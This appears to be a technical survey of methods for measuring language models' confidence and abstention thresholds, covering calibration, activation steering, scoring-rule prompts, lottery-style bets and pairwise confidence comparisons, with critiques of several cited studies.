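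The experimenter can run the ladder with and without an "equal" option. The indecision model from psychophysics treats "equal" as the answer when the evidence lies between two boundaries, so a ladder with three answers has two thresholds instead of one. A model might choose the gamble when the sure payment is at most 7 tokens, answer "equal" from 8 to 11 and take the sure payment from 12. The range from 8 to 11 shows how much of the ladder the model treats as a tie, and the forced version might put its single threshold inside that range, at 10. If the forced threshold moves from 8 to 12 when the options swap places, the order of the options is deciding the answers within the range.

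## Measuring the confidence at which a model answers instead of abstaining

A neutral answer such as "equal" lets a model decline a comparison, and "I don't know" lets it decline a factual question. For an abstention threshold, the level is the model's own confidence, which the experimenter can't set the way they set a sure payment. They have to measure it for each question and then find the point along those measurements where the model starts to answer:

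1. Ask each question with no option to abstain, and record the model's confidence in its answer.
2. Ask the same questions again in fresh contexts, this time with an option to abstain.
3. Regress abstaining on confidence, which means fitting a logistic curve for the probability of abstaining at each confidence.
4. Read off the confidence at which the curve crosses 50%.

Confidence needs to be measured in a separate prompt because an abstain option changes the reading. Probability given to abstaining is taken from the answers, so the regression would partly predict the choice from itself. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by telling GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to abstain below a given confidence. With confidence from the separate prompt, abstention correlated at −0.69 with confidence and at 0.63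 with the instructed threshold. With confidence from the prompt that offered abstention, the correlation with confidence strengthened to −0.91 and the correlation with the threshold fell to 0.11, because the instruction had already changed the confidence.

### Thresholds of four models

Kumaran and colleagues worked in four phases. Phase 1 measured confidence without an abstain option, and phase 2 added the option. In phase 3 they altered a model's internal confidence signal, and in phase 4 they put explicit thresholds in the prompt.

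The researchers used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Each question had four options, one of them right. They used another 1,000 questions for calibration, which adjusts confidence so that, for example, answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The raw probabilities were far too extreme, so they divided each model's logits by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The constant was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek.

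In phase 2, the fitted probability of abstaining was

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C · C + β_D · D)

where σ is the logistic function and C is the calibrated confidence from phase 1. D is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right, so a higher D means an easier question. Setting the probability to one half gives the threshold, and the slope gives what Kumaran and colleagues call the policy temperature, which is the transition width s:

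T = −(β₀ + β_D · D) / β_C

s = 1 / |β_C|

| Model | Right in phase 1 | Abstained in phase 2 | Abstention threshold | Transition width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% | 20 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 18 points |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74.2% | 18 points |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 67.5% | 22 points |

These transitions are gradual. With a width of 20 points, confidence has to rise by about 44 points for the abstention rate to fall from 75% to 25%. Each model saw each question once, and all but DeepSeek used greedy decoding, so most of the width comes from differences between questions that the confidence measure does not capture. Confidence was still by far the best available predictor of abstention. For GPT-4o, its standardized effect was about ten times that of the question's difficulty, how easily a search could find the relevant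 facts, or the question's topic and phrasing.

GPT-4o's threshold is less certain than the 77% in the table makes it appear. The published coefficients reproduce the other three thresholds, but GPT-4o's regression on confidence alone has an intercept of 2.746 and a slope of −4.871, which puts the 50% point at about 56%. The 77% comes from a fit that also includes difficulty. Adding difficulty barely improved the fit, so it is hard to see why it would move the threshold by 21 points. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4% of questions.

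All four thresholds were also measured under one particular instruction. The phase 2 prompt included a warning that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options" and added that it was better to be safe than sorry. Every question had a correct answer, but a model that believed the warning had a reason to abstain unrelated to its chance of being right about an ordinary question. The abstain option was also always number 5, so any pull toward that label or the last position affects the threshold too. Qwen's threshold of about 67.5% is therefore the confidence it needed to answer under this warning.

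### Changing the confidence signal directly

In phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether low confidence causes Gemma to abstain, which a regression can't show. They used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activations while it runs. To find the pattern, they took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to the abstain option and 25 on which the preference was weak. They then subtracted the average activations on the weak-preference questions from the average on the strong-preference questions.

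The next test used 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them. The strongest steering toward high confidence lowered that rate to 7.0%, and the strongest steering toward low confidence raised it to 66.5%. In a statistical decomposition, a change in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision accounted for 26%.

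The overall change is convincing, but the split is less so. The researchers picked the questions by the gap between the best answer and the abstain option (option 5), so the pattern may partly encode a preference for option 5. Their measure of the change in confidence also includes the probability of option 5, which largely determines the choice.

Steering also showed that Gemma's abstentions were poorly targeted. At its most cautious, Gemma answered 33.5% of questions and got 59.2% of those right. At its boldest, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. The extra answers were therefore right about half the time, not much less often than the answers it gave at its most cautious.

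### Following an instructed threshold

In phase 4 the prompt told each model to answer if it was more than T% confident and otherwise to choose option 5, which now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. T ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Kumaran and colleagues then calculated the instructed threshold at which a model with confidence C is as likely to abstain as to answer. Apart from a term for difficulty, it is

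T₅₀ = scale × C + shift

A model that follows the instruction has a scale of 1, a shift of 0 and a small transition width.

| Model | Scale | Shift | Transition width | T₅₀ at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 31.0 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 16.6 | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 39.3 | 75.7% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 29.3 | 67.1% |

All four models responded to the instruction, but none followed it closely. At 50% confidence, GPT-4o's formula gives a T₅₀ of about −8, so the model abstained more often than not even when told to answer at any confidence above zero.

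DeepSeek has nearly the ideal scale, but its transition is so gradual that the instructed threshold must rise 86 points to move the abstention rate from 25% to 75%. The last column also leaves out the difficulty term. For a question of average difficulty, DeepSeek's coefficients give a T₅₀ of about 96%.

Gemma's row comes from a different prompt. With the wording used for the other models, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the instructed threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and kept one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. This shows that some wording can make Gemma use a threshold, but it is little evidence of how Gemma responds to typical wording.

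### The threshold that payoffs call for

An instructed threshold tells the model where to switch. A scoring rule instead states what each outcome is worth, and the best threshold follows from it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and abstaining earns 0. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

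This is greater than 0, the score for abstaining, when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains (λ = 1), the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to 75% with λ = 3 and 90% with λ = 9. With λ = 0, as on most benchmarks, guessing never scores worse than abstaining.

Missing the threshold matters more when wrong answers carry a larger penalty. With a penalty of λ = 9, answering a question with a 70% chance of being right loses 2 points on average, while abstaining loses nothing.

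Solving the formula for λ gives the penalty at which a threshold T is optimal, λ = T/(1 − T). DeepSeek's phase 2 threshold of 74.2% would be optimal if the penalty for a wrong answer were 2.9 times the reward for a right one, and Gemma's 38.4% if it were 0.6 times the reward.

If abstaining earns a reward γ, the model should answer when p > (λ + γ)/(1 + λ). Kalai and colleagues proposed a simpler rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t points for abstaining. The optimal threshold is then t.

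### Whether models follow a stated scoring rule

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, put the first kind of rule in the prompt. They varied λ from 0.1 to 100, which moves the optimal threshold from 9% to 99%. Ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, answered questions from three benchmarks and stated their confidence. Abstention rates hardly changed with λ. Stated confidence hardly changed either, so the models weren't becoming more certain as the penalty for errors rose. Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

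Wang and colleagues measured how often a model's decision to answer or abstain matched the decision implied by its stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, the match rate at λ = 10 and above ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A high match rate isn't necessarily good, because a model that states 95% confidence in everything is consistent when it answers everything at λ = 10.

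The researchers also applied the optimal rule to the models' stated confidence after the fact, which improved every model's score on that benchmark. GPT-5 nano's score rose from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But no model scored above 0, the score for always abstaining, because the stated confidence was too high.

Rewarding abstention has a larger effect than penalizing errors, but the size of the reward matters little. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) offered GPT-5 mini 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and, in some prompts, a reward for saying "I don't know". They asked it 14,267 factual questions from PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects.

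| Reward for abstaining | Optimal threshold | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 84.8% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 68.8% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 68.9% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68.2% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 64.8% |

A reward of 0.2 for abstaining cut the share of questions answered by 16 percentage points, and raising the reward to 0.8 cut it by only 4 more. In a more extreme test, models got 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, so the best policy was never to answer. GPT-5 mini still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

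The prompt may have weakened the model's response to the payoffs by telling it to say "I don't know" if it "truly" did not know. That instruction doesn't depend on the payoffs, so a model following it would ignore the reward.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of the wording. He tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using Kalai and colleagues' rule. A model complies if it answers exactly when its own probability of being right exceeds t. An experimenter can't observe that probability but can check two consequences of compliance. As t rises, a compliant model never answers a larger share of the questions, and it never answers a question that it declined at a lower threshold.

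Moon tested each threshold with and without a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". At t = 0.75, this line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should raise it. An evaluator who tested only one threshold, with the line, would have seen frequent abstention and might have mistaken it for caution about errors.

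The second check failed too. Without the line, decisions switched back and forth across five thresholds on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40.1% for one version. The flat 91% is harder to interpret. A model that gave nearly every answer less than a 50% chance of being right would be following the instructions if it abstained at all these thresholds. On the questions that accounted for almost all its abstentions, the final version of OLMo 3 was right only 32% of the time when Moon forced it to answer.

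To remove the model's own uncertainty from the test, Moon also supplied the probability. A prompt showed the model a candidate answer, stated that it had, for example, a 70% chance of being correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain at a stated threshold t. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores t scores 0. The average score was 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their abstention rates on real questions changed by only 3.4 and 2.6 points between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9, so a model that can apply a threshold to a stated probability may not apply it to its own confidence.

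Moon tested only open models with up to 32 billion parameters. He notes that in Kalai and colleagues' case study, four frontier models did abstain more as t rose, although at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 they all scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. That result and phase 4 of Kumaran and colleagues' study suggest that larger models respond to thresholds but by the wrong amount.

Applying the threshold outside the model works more predictably. Moon asked each model in a fresh chat whether its answer was correct, calibrated the probability of "yes", and released the answer only if the result exceeded t. The system then answered 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. This method controls the system's behavior but doesn't measure the model's own threshold.

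### Delegating to a teammate

All these designs rely on an "abstain" or "I don't know" answer, and training may have taught a model when such phrases are polite or expected. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids such phrases with the Delegate Game, which is based partly on tests that let animals opt out of difficult trials. The model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and the goal is to maximize the team's right answers. Before the game, the prompt shows how the teammate did on earlier questions from the same set.

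If the teammate is right with probability q, the model does best to delegate whenever its own chance of being right is below q. Varying the teammate's record therefore produces a range of thresholds without any mention of penalties or confidence.

Ackerman used the game mainly to test whether models can predict which questions they are likely to get wrong. He ran it with 447 science questions and 500 factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. He correlated a model's decision to answer a question with whether it had answered that question correctly in an earlier test, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. A model could base its decision on these signs instead of its own confidence.

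The correlations were weak, at most 0.3, and few models showed a correlation on all four question sets. Replacing correctness with the entropy of the answer probabilities, which is high when a model spreads its probability over several options, gave correlations of up to nearly 0.5. Entropy is a fairer measure because it doesn't require the confidence signal to be accurate.

Nearly all the models responded to q in the right direction, delegating more to a better teammate. But some rarely delegated even when the teammate had a perfect record and delegating had no downside. Their thresholds in this game partly reflect a reluctance to delegate, just as Kumaran and colleagues' thresholds partly reflect a reaction to the warning about unanswerable questions.

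### What scale the threshold is on

A model's choices to answer or abstain show which questions fall on each side of its confidence threshold, but the threshold's numerical value depends on the scale the experimenter used. Suppose a model abstains whenever its confidence c is below T. For any increasing function g, the rule "abstain when g(c) is below g(T)" gives the same decisions.

Kumaran and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o's confidence by dividing its logits by 4.1. If only two options had any real probability, a calibrated confidence of 77% would correspond to a raw confidence of 99.3%. For DeepSeek, they divided by 29.3, so the raw equivalent of its 74.2% threshold would be indistinguishable from 100%. The same answers could therefore suggest that a model is moderately cautious or that it requires certainty, depending on whether the threshold is given as calibrated or raw confidence.

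For the same reason, observing when a model abstains can't separate its confidence from its caution. A model that underestimates its chances of being correct by ten percentage points and requires 60% confidence to answer makes the same choices as a well-calibrated one that requires 70%.

Stated confidence has this problem too, because models use the scale differently. In Zong and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o mini stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1.0 for most of the answers it released, including many wrong ones, while GPT-5 mini's stated confidence varied over much of the range. A stated confidence threshold of 0.8 would therefore mean different things for the two models.

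To be comparable across models, thresholds must be expressed as calibrated probabilities of being right. A threshold of 70% then means that the model is equally likely to answer or abstain on questions it would get right 70% of the time if it had to answer. An evaluator can also compare this threshold with λ/(1 + λ), the threshold that is optimal under the evaluator's payoffs.

Calibration also corrects a bias caused by measurement noise, which pushes the fitted threshold away from the model's average confidence. Suppose a model's real threshold is 60% and its average confidence is 50%, but half the variance in its measured confidence is random error. A measured 70% then corresponds on average to a real 60%, so the fitted threshold is 70%. Calibration moves each measurement toward the average and the threshold back to 60%, provided the confidence that drives the model's decisions is accurate.

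Kumaran and colleagues' data suggest that such noise is large. Calibrated and stated confidence correlated at only 0.32 to 0.43, and in all four models, adding either measure to the other improved the prediction of abstaining, so neither fully measures what the decision depends on.

A confidence scale has to be calibrated separately for each model, on questions like those in the test. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, started from the logit difference between "True" and "False" when Qwen3-14B judged an answer. They used 500 trivia questions to fit a conversion from such scores to probabilities, then applied it unchanged to a second set of questions. Their best system, trained to judge answers, did well on the trivia questions but scored lower on the second set than always abstaining would have. Moon found the same when he moved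 from trivia to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75.

Calibrated confidence still has some error, even on similar questions. In Kumaran and colleagues' test data, it differed from accuracy by an average of 3 to 4 points for GPT-4o and Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 11 for DeepSeek. The 7-point difference between Qwen's and DeepSeek's thresholds is therefore too small to show that DeepSeek is more cautious.

The confidence signal must also help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it doesn't, calibration gives every answer the model's average accuracy, leaving no range in which to find a threshold. Stated confidence was close to uninformative in Kumaran and colleagues' data. The chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one was between 53% and 60%, where 50% is no better than guessing. For calibrated confidence, it was between 63% and 75%.

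If a model doesn't return token probabilities, an experimenter can use its stated confidence, or the share of its repeated answers that agree, and calibrate that measure. Another option is to let the model choose between a bet on its answer and a lottery with known odds, so that the choice includes a known probability.

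## Measuring confidence through bets and comparisons between questions

In the lottery method, an experimenter offers a chooser two ways to win the same prize. The first wins if the chooser's answer to a question is right, and the second wins with a known probability q. The experimenter varies q to find the value at which the chooser takes each option equally often. That value is the chooser's subjective probability of being right.

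Let p be the subjective probability, M the prize, and u(x) the value the chooser places on winning x. The two options are worth

bet on the answer: p · u(M) + (1 − p) · u(0)

lottery: q · u(M) + (1 − q) · u(0)

and the difference between them is

(p − q) · [u(M) − u(0)]

The bracket is positive for anyone who prefers the prize to nothing, so the bet is better when q is below p, the lottery is better when q is above p, and the chooser is indifferent when q equals p. Risk aversion doesn't change this, because it concerns how much the chooser values amounts between 0 and M, and neither option pays such an amount.

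Suppose a model has answered a question and can either bet that its answer is correct or take a lottery that wins with probability q. Either option pays 20 tokens if it wins. The model takes the lottery 12% of the time at q = 0.6, 50% at 0.7 and 88% at 0.8. Its subjective probability that the answer is correct is therefore 70%, and the transition width is 0.05.

Replacing the lottery with a sure payment would give a different result. If the model values x tokens at √x, it values a 70% chance of 20 tokens the same as 9.8 tokens for sure. An experimenter who divided 9.8 by 20 would conclude that the model is 49% confident. Penalties for wrong answers have the same weakness. Those that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes writing into test instructions produce the intended threshold only if the model maximizes its average score.

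### The lottery method with people

In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025) used the method with 118 people at a university laboratory. Participants saw a grid of 100 black and white squares, for either a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds, and estimated the percentage of white squares. They then chose between winning 3 dollars if their estimate was within three percentage points of the truth and winning 3 dollars with a known probability.

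The researchers asked each person for a switch point instead of asking about many values of q. A computer then drew q at random. The person got the lottery if q was above the switch point and the bet on their own estimate otherwise. People have the best chance of winning if they name their true confidence. For example, someone who is 70% confident but names 50% will sometimes get a lottery with a 60% chance of winning instead of a bet they think has a 70% chance.

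However, a careless answer lowers the chance of winning only slightly. If q is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, naming r instead of p lowers it by (p − r)²/2, which is two percentage points in this example. Some people also misunderstand the procedure. When the grid was entirely black, 14 of the 118 participants failed to report complete confidence in at least one of two tests, although nearly all of them had estimated the percentage correctly.

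The derivation assumes that the chooser values a bet on an answer they feel 70% sure of the same as a lottery with a 70% chance of winning. Chan and colleagues call this their most substantial assumption. The method understates the confidence of a chooser who dislikes unknown odds, because they switch to the lottery too early, and overstates it for one who enjoys betting on their own judgment, because they switch too late.

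### Adapting it to a language model

With a model, the experimenter doesn't need the random draw and can ask about each value of q directly:

1. Ask the question in a fresh context and record the answer.
2. In new contexts, show the model the question and its answer, and offer the bet or the lottery at each level of q. Swap the order and the labels.
3. Fit a curve for each question. The 50% point is the model's subjective probability for that answer.
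4. Group questions with similar thresholds and check how often the answers were right.

The model must answer before it is offered a bet, because the bet can change its answer. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) describes a test with four multiple-choice questions, where someone who also earns money by predicting their score may earn the most by answering each one differently. This makes the score predictable by guaranteeing exactly one right answer, even if repeating the most likely answer would earn a higher score on average. The paper's remedy is to keep the reward for the prediction small compared with the reward for the answers. With a model, the experimenter can leave the bet out of the first prompt.

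A separate test can measure the model's preference for known odds. The prompt describes a bag of red and black balls in unknown proportions and offers the prize if a ball drawn at random has the color the model names. The model has no reason to favor either color, so its chance of winning is 50%. If it switches to the lottery at q = 0.4, it has a ten-percentage-point preference for known odds, at least near the middle of the scale.

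As of December 2026, no published study seems to use the lottery method on a model's own answers. This may be partly because eleven levels with ten repeats each take 110 calls per question. Bisection would reduce the number of calls, especially for models that switch abruptly.

### Bets on outside events

Researchers have offered models bets on events in the world. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a model's bets, decisions and stated probabilities could all come from one belief. The cases came from medical records, transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. In each domain, the researchers gave each model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases.

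Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. A third group included a rule for the decision, expressed as a probability above which to act, how bad one kind of error is relative to the other, or the odds of a bet. For example, a threshold of 33% is equivalent to counting a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to a bet at 2:1 odds.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case had one hidden number, the model's degree of belief. They estimated it from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where 50% would be guessing. The predictions also worked for a way of stating the rule that Smolin and Wilder had not used in the estimates. For weaker models, predictions for new ways of stating the rule were much less accurate.

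This is good evidence that a strong model's bets and stated probabilities agree about outside events, but not that they agree about the model's own answers, where the evidence is mostly inside the model instead of in the prompt. A bet at 2:1 odds also makes the choice depend on attitude to risk again. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* builds several decisions from a single threshold. At 25%, they include staking 100 to win 300 and paying 100 for insurance that pays out 400. A risk-averse chooser who thinks the event is 25% likely refuses the bet but buys the insurance.

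The size of a bet is even harder to convert into a probability. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet fictional coins on their yes/no judgments. Bets of at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, and tiny bets were much less reliable, so bet size did reflect confidence. But at even odds, a chooser who cares only about the average payout should bet the maximum whether its confidence is 51% or 99%, so intermediate bets reflect caution as well as confidence.

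### Probability phrases as lotteries

The closest published use of the lottery method itself replaces the bet on an answer with a phrase. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* had models choose between a p% chance of 100 dollars and an option described as, for example, "likely" to win 100 dollars. The ladder ran from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points. The researchers found the probability at which a model chose each option half the time by drawing a straight line between the two nearest levels. These are the results for five of the 14 phrases, next to the values that people gave in earlier research:

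| Phrase | People | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 95% | 82.7% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.2% |
| likely | 80% | 4.8% | 65.0% | 50.1% | 45.7% |
| possible | 60% | 4.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| uncertain | 50% | 35.6% | 3.0% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| unlikely | 25% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

The values below 5% and above 95% are outside the ladder and match linear interpolation to an assumed endpoint at 0% or 100%. For example, a model that chooses the phrase every time at 95% gets a value of 97.5%. These values are better reported as "below 5%" and "above 95%".

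It's also doubtful that Gemini takes "possible" to mean a chance of about 4%. If a model prefers any stated percentage to a vague description, it will switch to the percentage very early on most phrases, as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini do on three of the five here. Chan and colleagues warn about this dislike of unknown odds, and the experiment can't separate its effect from the meaning of the phrase. The researchers conclude that models agree on the relative strength of the phrases, but Qwen2.5-7B puts "likely" far below "unlikely".

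In an earlier version, the researchers used longer phrases, and some of the curves crossed 50% several times. Qwen2.5-7B chose a 15% chance over a prize it was "extremely certain" to win. They then switched to shorter phrases, so the results describe a set of phrases chosen after the first set failed.

They then tested stability by replacing the percentages in a set of gambles with phrases that the model had valued similarly. Estimates of risk aversion changed little for most models. Estimates of loss aversion, which is how much more a loss counts than an equal gain, changed more. For Qwen2.5-32B, the estimate rose from 1.21 to 2.01 when phrases replaced the percentages in the riskier option.

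Some of this change probably comes from the substitution. In the gambles for Llama-3.1-8B, "likely" stood for 30% and "almost certain" for 70%. The model's own values for these phrases were 42% and 88%, which add up to 130%, so the researchers scaled them down to 32% and 68%. The prompt still called one outcome of the gamble "likely" and the other "almost certain", which can't both be true.

### Contracts accepted and declined

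Models have also made bets on their own success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine contracts to write short Python programs. A correct program earned 1 dollar, an incorrect one cost 1 dollar, and declining cost nothing. For each contract, the model stated how likely it was to succeed and then accepted or declined. It saw the outcome before the next offer. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, and ran 512 series.

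To infer the thresholds, Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by the model's earnings so far, w. In each group they looked for the stated likelihood that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly classified nearly all the decisions. At the threshold p_T, accepting and declining are equally good:

p_T · u(w + 1) + (1 − p_T) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

Rearranging gives the value of gaining the next dollar relative to the value of losing one:

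[u(w + 1) − u(w)] / [u(w) − u(w − 1)] = (1 − p_T) / p_T

At a threshold of 50%, a model weighs gains and losses equally, while at 70% it values a gained dollar 0.43 times as much as a lost one. Barkan and colleagues found that every model was risk averse.

They also found that each model's value for money always rose with the amount, and counted this as a sign of rational choice. But the right-hand side of the formula is positive for any threshold between 0 and 1, so the result was guaranteed. The finding that a threshold predicts the decisions is more informative. But the model wrote its estimate before its decision in the same reply, so it could easily have made the decision fit the estimate.

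The evidence for risk aversion has two other explanations. The prompt told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to be more careful after failures, which would raise the threshold of any model that follows instructions. The models were also overconfident, estimating their chance of success at above 50% on average for tasks they failed half the time. If a model succeeds only half the time when it estimates 70%, then by accepting contracts at 70% and above it makes the same choices as a risk-neutral contractor with accurate estimates.

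Replacing the option to decline with a lottery would remove the effect of the model's attitude to risk. The model could either take the bet or take a ticket that pays 1 dollar with probability q and costs 1 dollar otherwise. Both options would then have the same two outcomes, so the value of q at which the model switches between them would be its probability of success.

The series also shows that a threshold can move within one conversation. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the offers, a much larger drop than in its average estimate. Its profits rose, but it got no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

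### Comparing confidence in two questions

Another way to measure a model's confidence without asking for a number is to show it two questions and ask which one it is more confident about. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) did this in *Language Models Prefer What They Know* because models use only a few values on a rating scale. In earlier work, GPT-4 had given a confidence of 0.9 for half of all questions across 12 datasets.

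The researchers had each model answer 250 multiple-choice questions from each of 14 datasets. They paired each question with others at random and showed the model both questions and its answers. They treated the questions as players in a tournament and turned the results into scores in three ways:

- Elo, the rating system used in chess, starts all questions at the same score. After each comparison, the winner's score rises and the loser's falls, with larger changes for more surprising results.
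- TrueSkill gives each question an estimated score and an uncertainty, which shrinks as the comparisons accumulate.
- Bradley–Terry fits all the scores at once.

To compare these scores with other measures of confidence, Shrivastava and colleagues let the model skip the questions it was least confident about and averaged its accuracy over every possible share of questions answered. The table shows the gain, in percentage points, of the best of the three scoring methods over two baselines. The first baseline is a single confidence rating, and the second combines 15 sampled answers and ratings.

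| Model | Gain over a single rating | Gain over repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 1.7 |

Choosing the best of three methods for each model makes the gains over repeated sampling look slightly larger, but the choice hardly affects the scores. For Llama, the three methods scored 81.9%, 82.3% and 82.1%. The gains are modest for every model except Llama. All five models date from 2023 or 2024.

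Removing GPT-4o's own answers from the prompt lowered its score from 87.2% to 81.9%, below the 84.0% for a single rating. When asked to reason before comparing, GPT-4o did no better, and it sometimes invented evidence and became confident in both answers.

### Why comparisons give a ranking and no threshold

In Bradley–Terry and Elo, the probability that one question beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding the same amount to every score changes none of the predictions, so the data can't show how high the scores are overall.

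Suppose a model's choice between two questions depends only on the difference between its log-odds of answering each correctly. On an easy set of three questions, its chances of being right are 50%, 73% and 88%, which are log-odds of 0, 1 and 2. On a hard set, they are 12%, 27% and 50%, or −2, −1 and 0. Comparisons within the two sets would show the same pattern, but a model with an abstention threshold of 60% should answer two questions in the easy set and none in the hard set.

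Shrivastava and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so the lowest-ranked question always gets 0 and the highest gets 1, even if the model answers everything correctly. The rescaled scores work for choosing which questions to skip, but a score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of being right.

An experimenter can fix the scale by adding anchors, which are items with a known probability. Suppose the model gets some anchor questions right 50% of the time and others 90% of the time, as measured on many similar questions. These rates correspond to log-odds of 0 and 2.2. If the anchors have scores of 1 and 3, a straight line between them gives a question with a score of 2 log-odds of 1.1, or a 75% chance of a correct answer. More than two anchors would show whether a straight line fits reasonably well.

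An anchor can also be a lottery ticket with a stated chance of winning. Choosing between a question and a ticket is the lottery method, so one fit could combine these choices with comparisons between questions. Anchoring on questions with measured accuracy converts the scores to how often the model is right, while anchoring on tickets converts them to the probability of being right that its choices imply. The difference between the two would measure overconfidence.

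### Whether choices and ratings agree

If ratings and choices both came from one inner sense of confidence, an experimenter could calculate one from the other. *Relation Between Confidence in Yes-No and Forced-Choice Tasks* (McKenzie, Wixted and colleagues, 2001) tested this in people. Suppose someone is 80% sure that statement A is true and 40% sure that an unrelated statement B is true, then learns that exactly one of them is true. Beforehand, the chance of A being true and B false was 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the chance of the reverse was 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Their confidence in A should therefore rise to 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08), or about 86%.

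In the first of two experiments, 78 students received pairs of such numbers and gave their new confidence in each statement. They paid too little attention to the other statement. For students who had no further instructions, the best-fitting formula gives about 83% for A and 24% for B, a total of 107%. When other students had to make their two answers add up to 100%, the best-fitting formula changed to a simple average of confidence in A and doubt about B, which gives 70% for A. In a second experiment with real statements, McKenzie and colleagues again ruled out the formula from probability theory.

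Evidence on models also suggests that the two formats differ. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B to rate their confidence, to compare their confidence in two questions, or both. Training on ratings improved the ratings. On school math problems, the chance that GPT-4.1 mini rated a right answer above a wrong one rose from 53% to 76%. But training on one task didn't reliably improve the other. Either the two tasks draw on different information, or the training mostly taught each model how to use one answer format. In either case, a threshold measured with ratings may not apply to comparisons.

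A stated probability can also disagree with the choices it is supposed to explain. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test based on outcomes. If a model's stated probability is the belief behind its choices, the choices should add no information about the outcome once the stated probability is known. Suppose a model states 70% confidence in each of a hundred answers and bets on half of them. If the answers it bets on are right more often than the others, its bets reflect information that the stated 70% leaves out.

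Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence without any mention of abstaining. Later, each model saw its answer again and either committed to it or replaced it with "I don't know". Stated confidence separated the answers a model kept from those it withdrew better than it separated right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUC gap of 0.16. The gap was close to zero for calibrated token probabilities.

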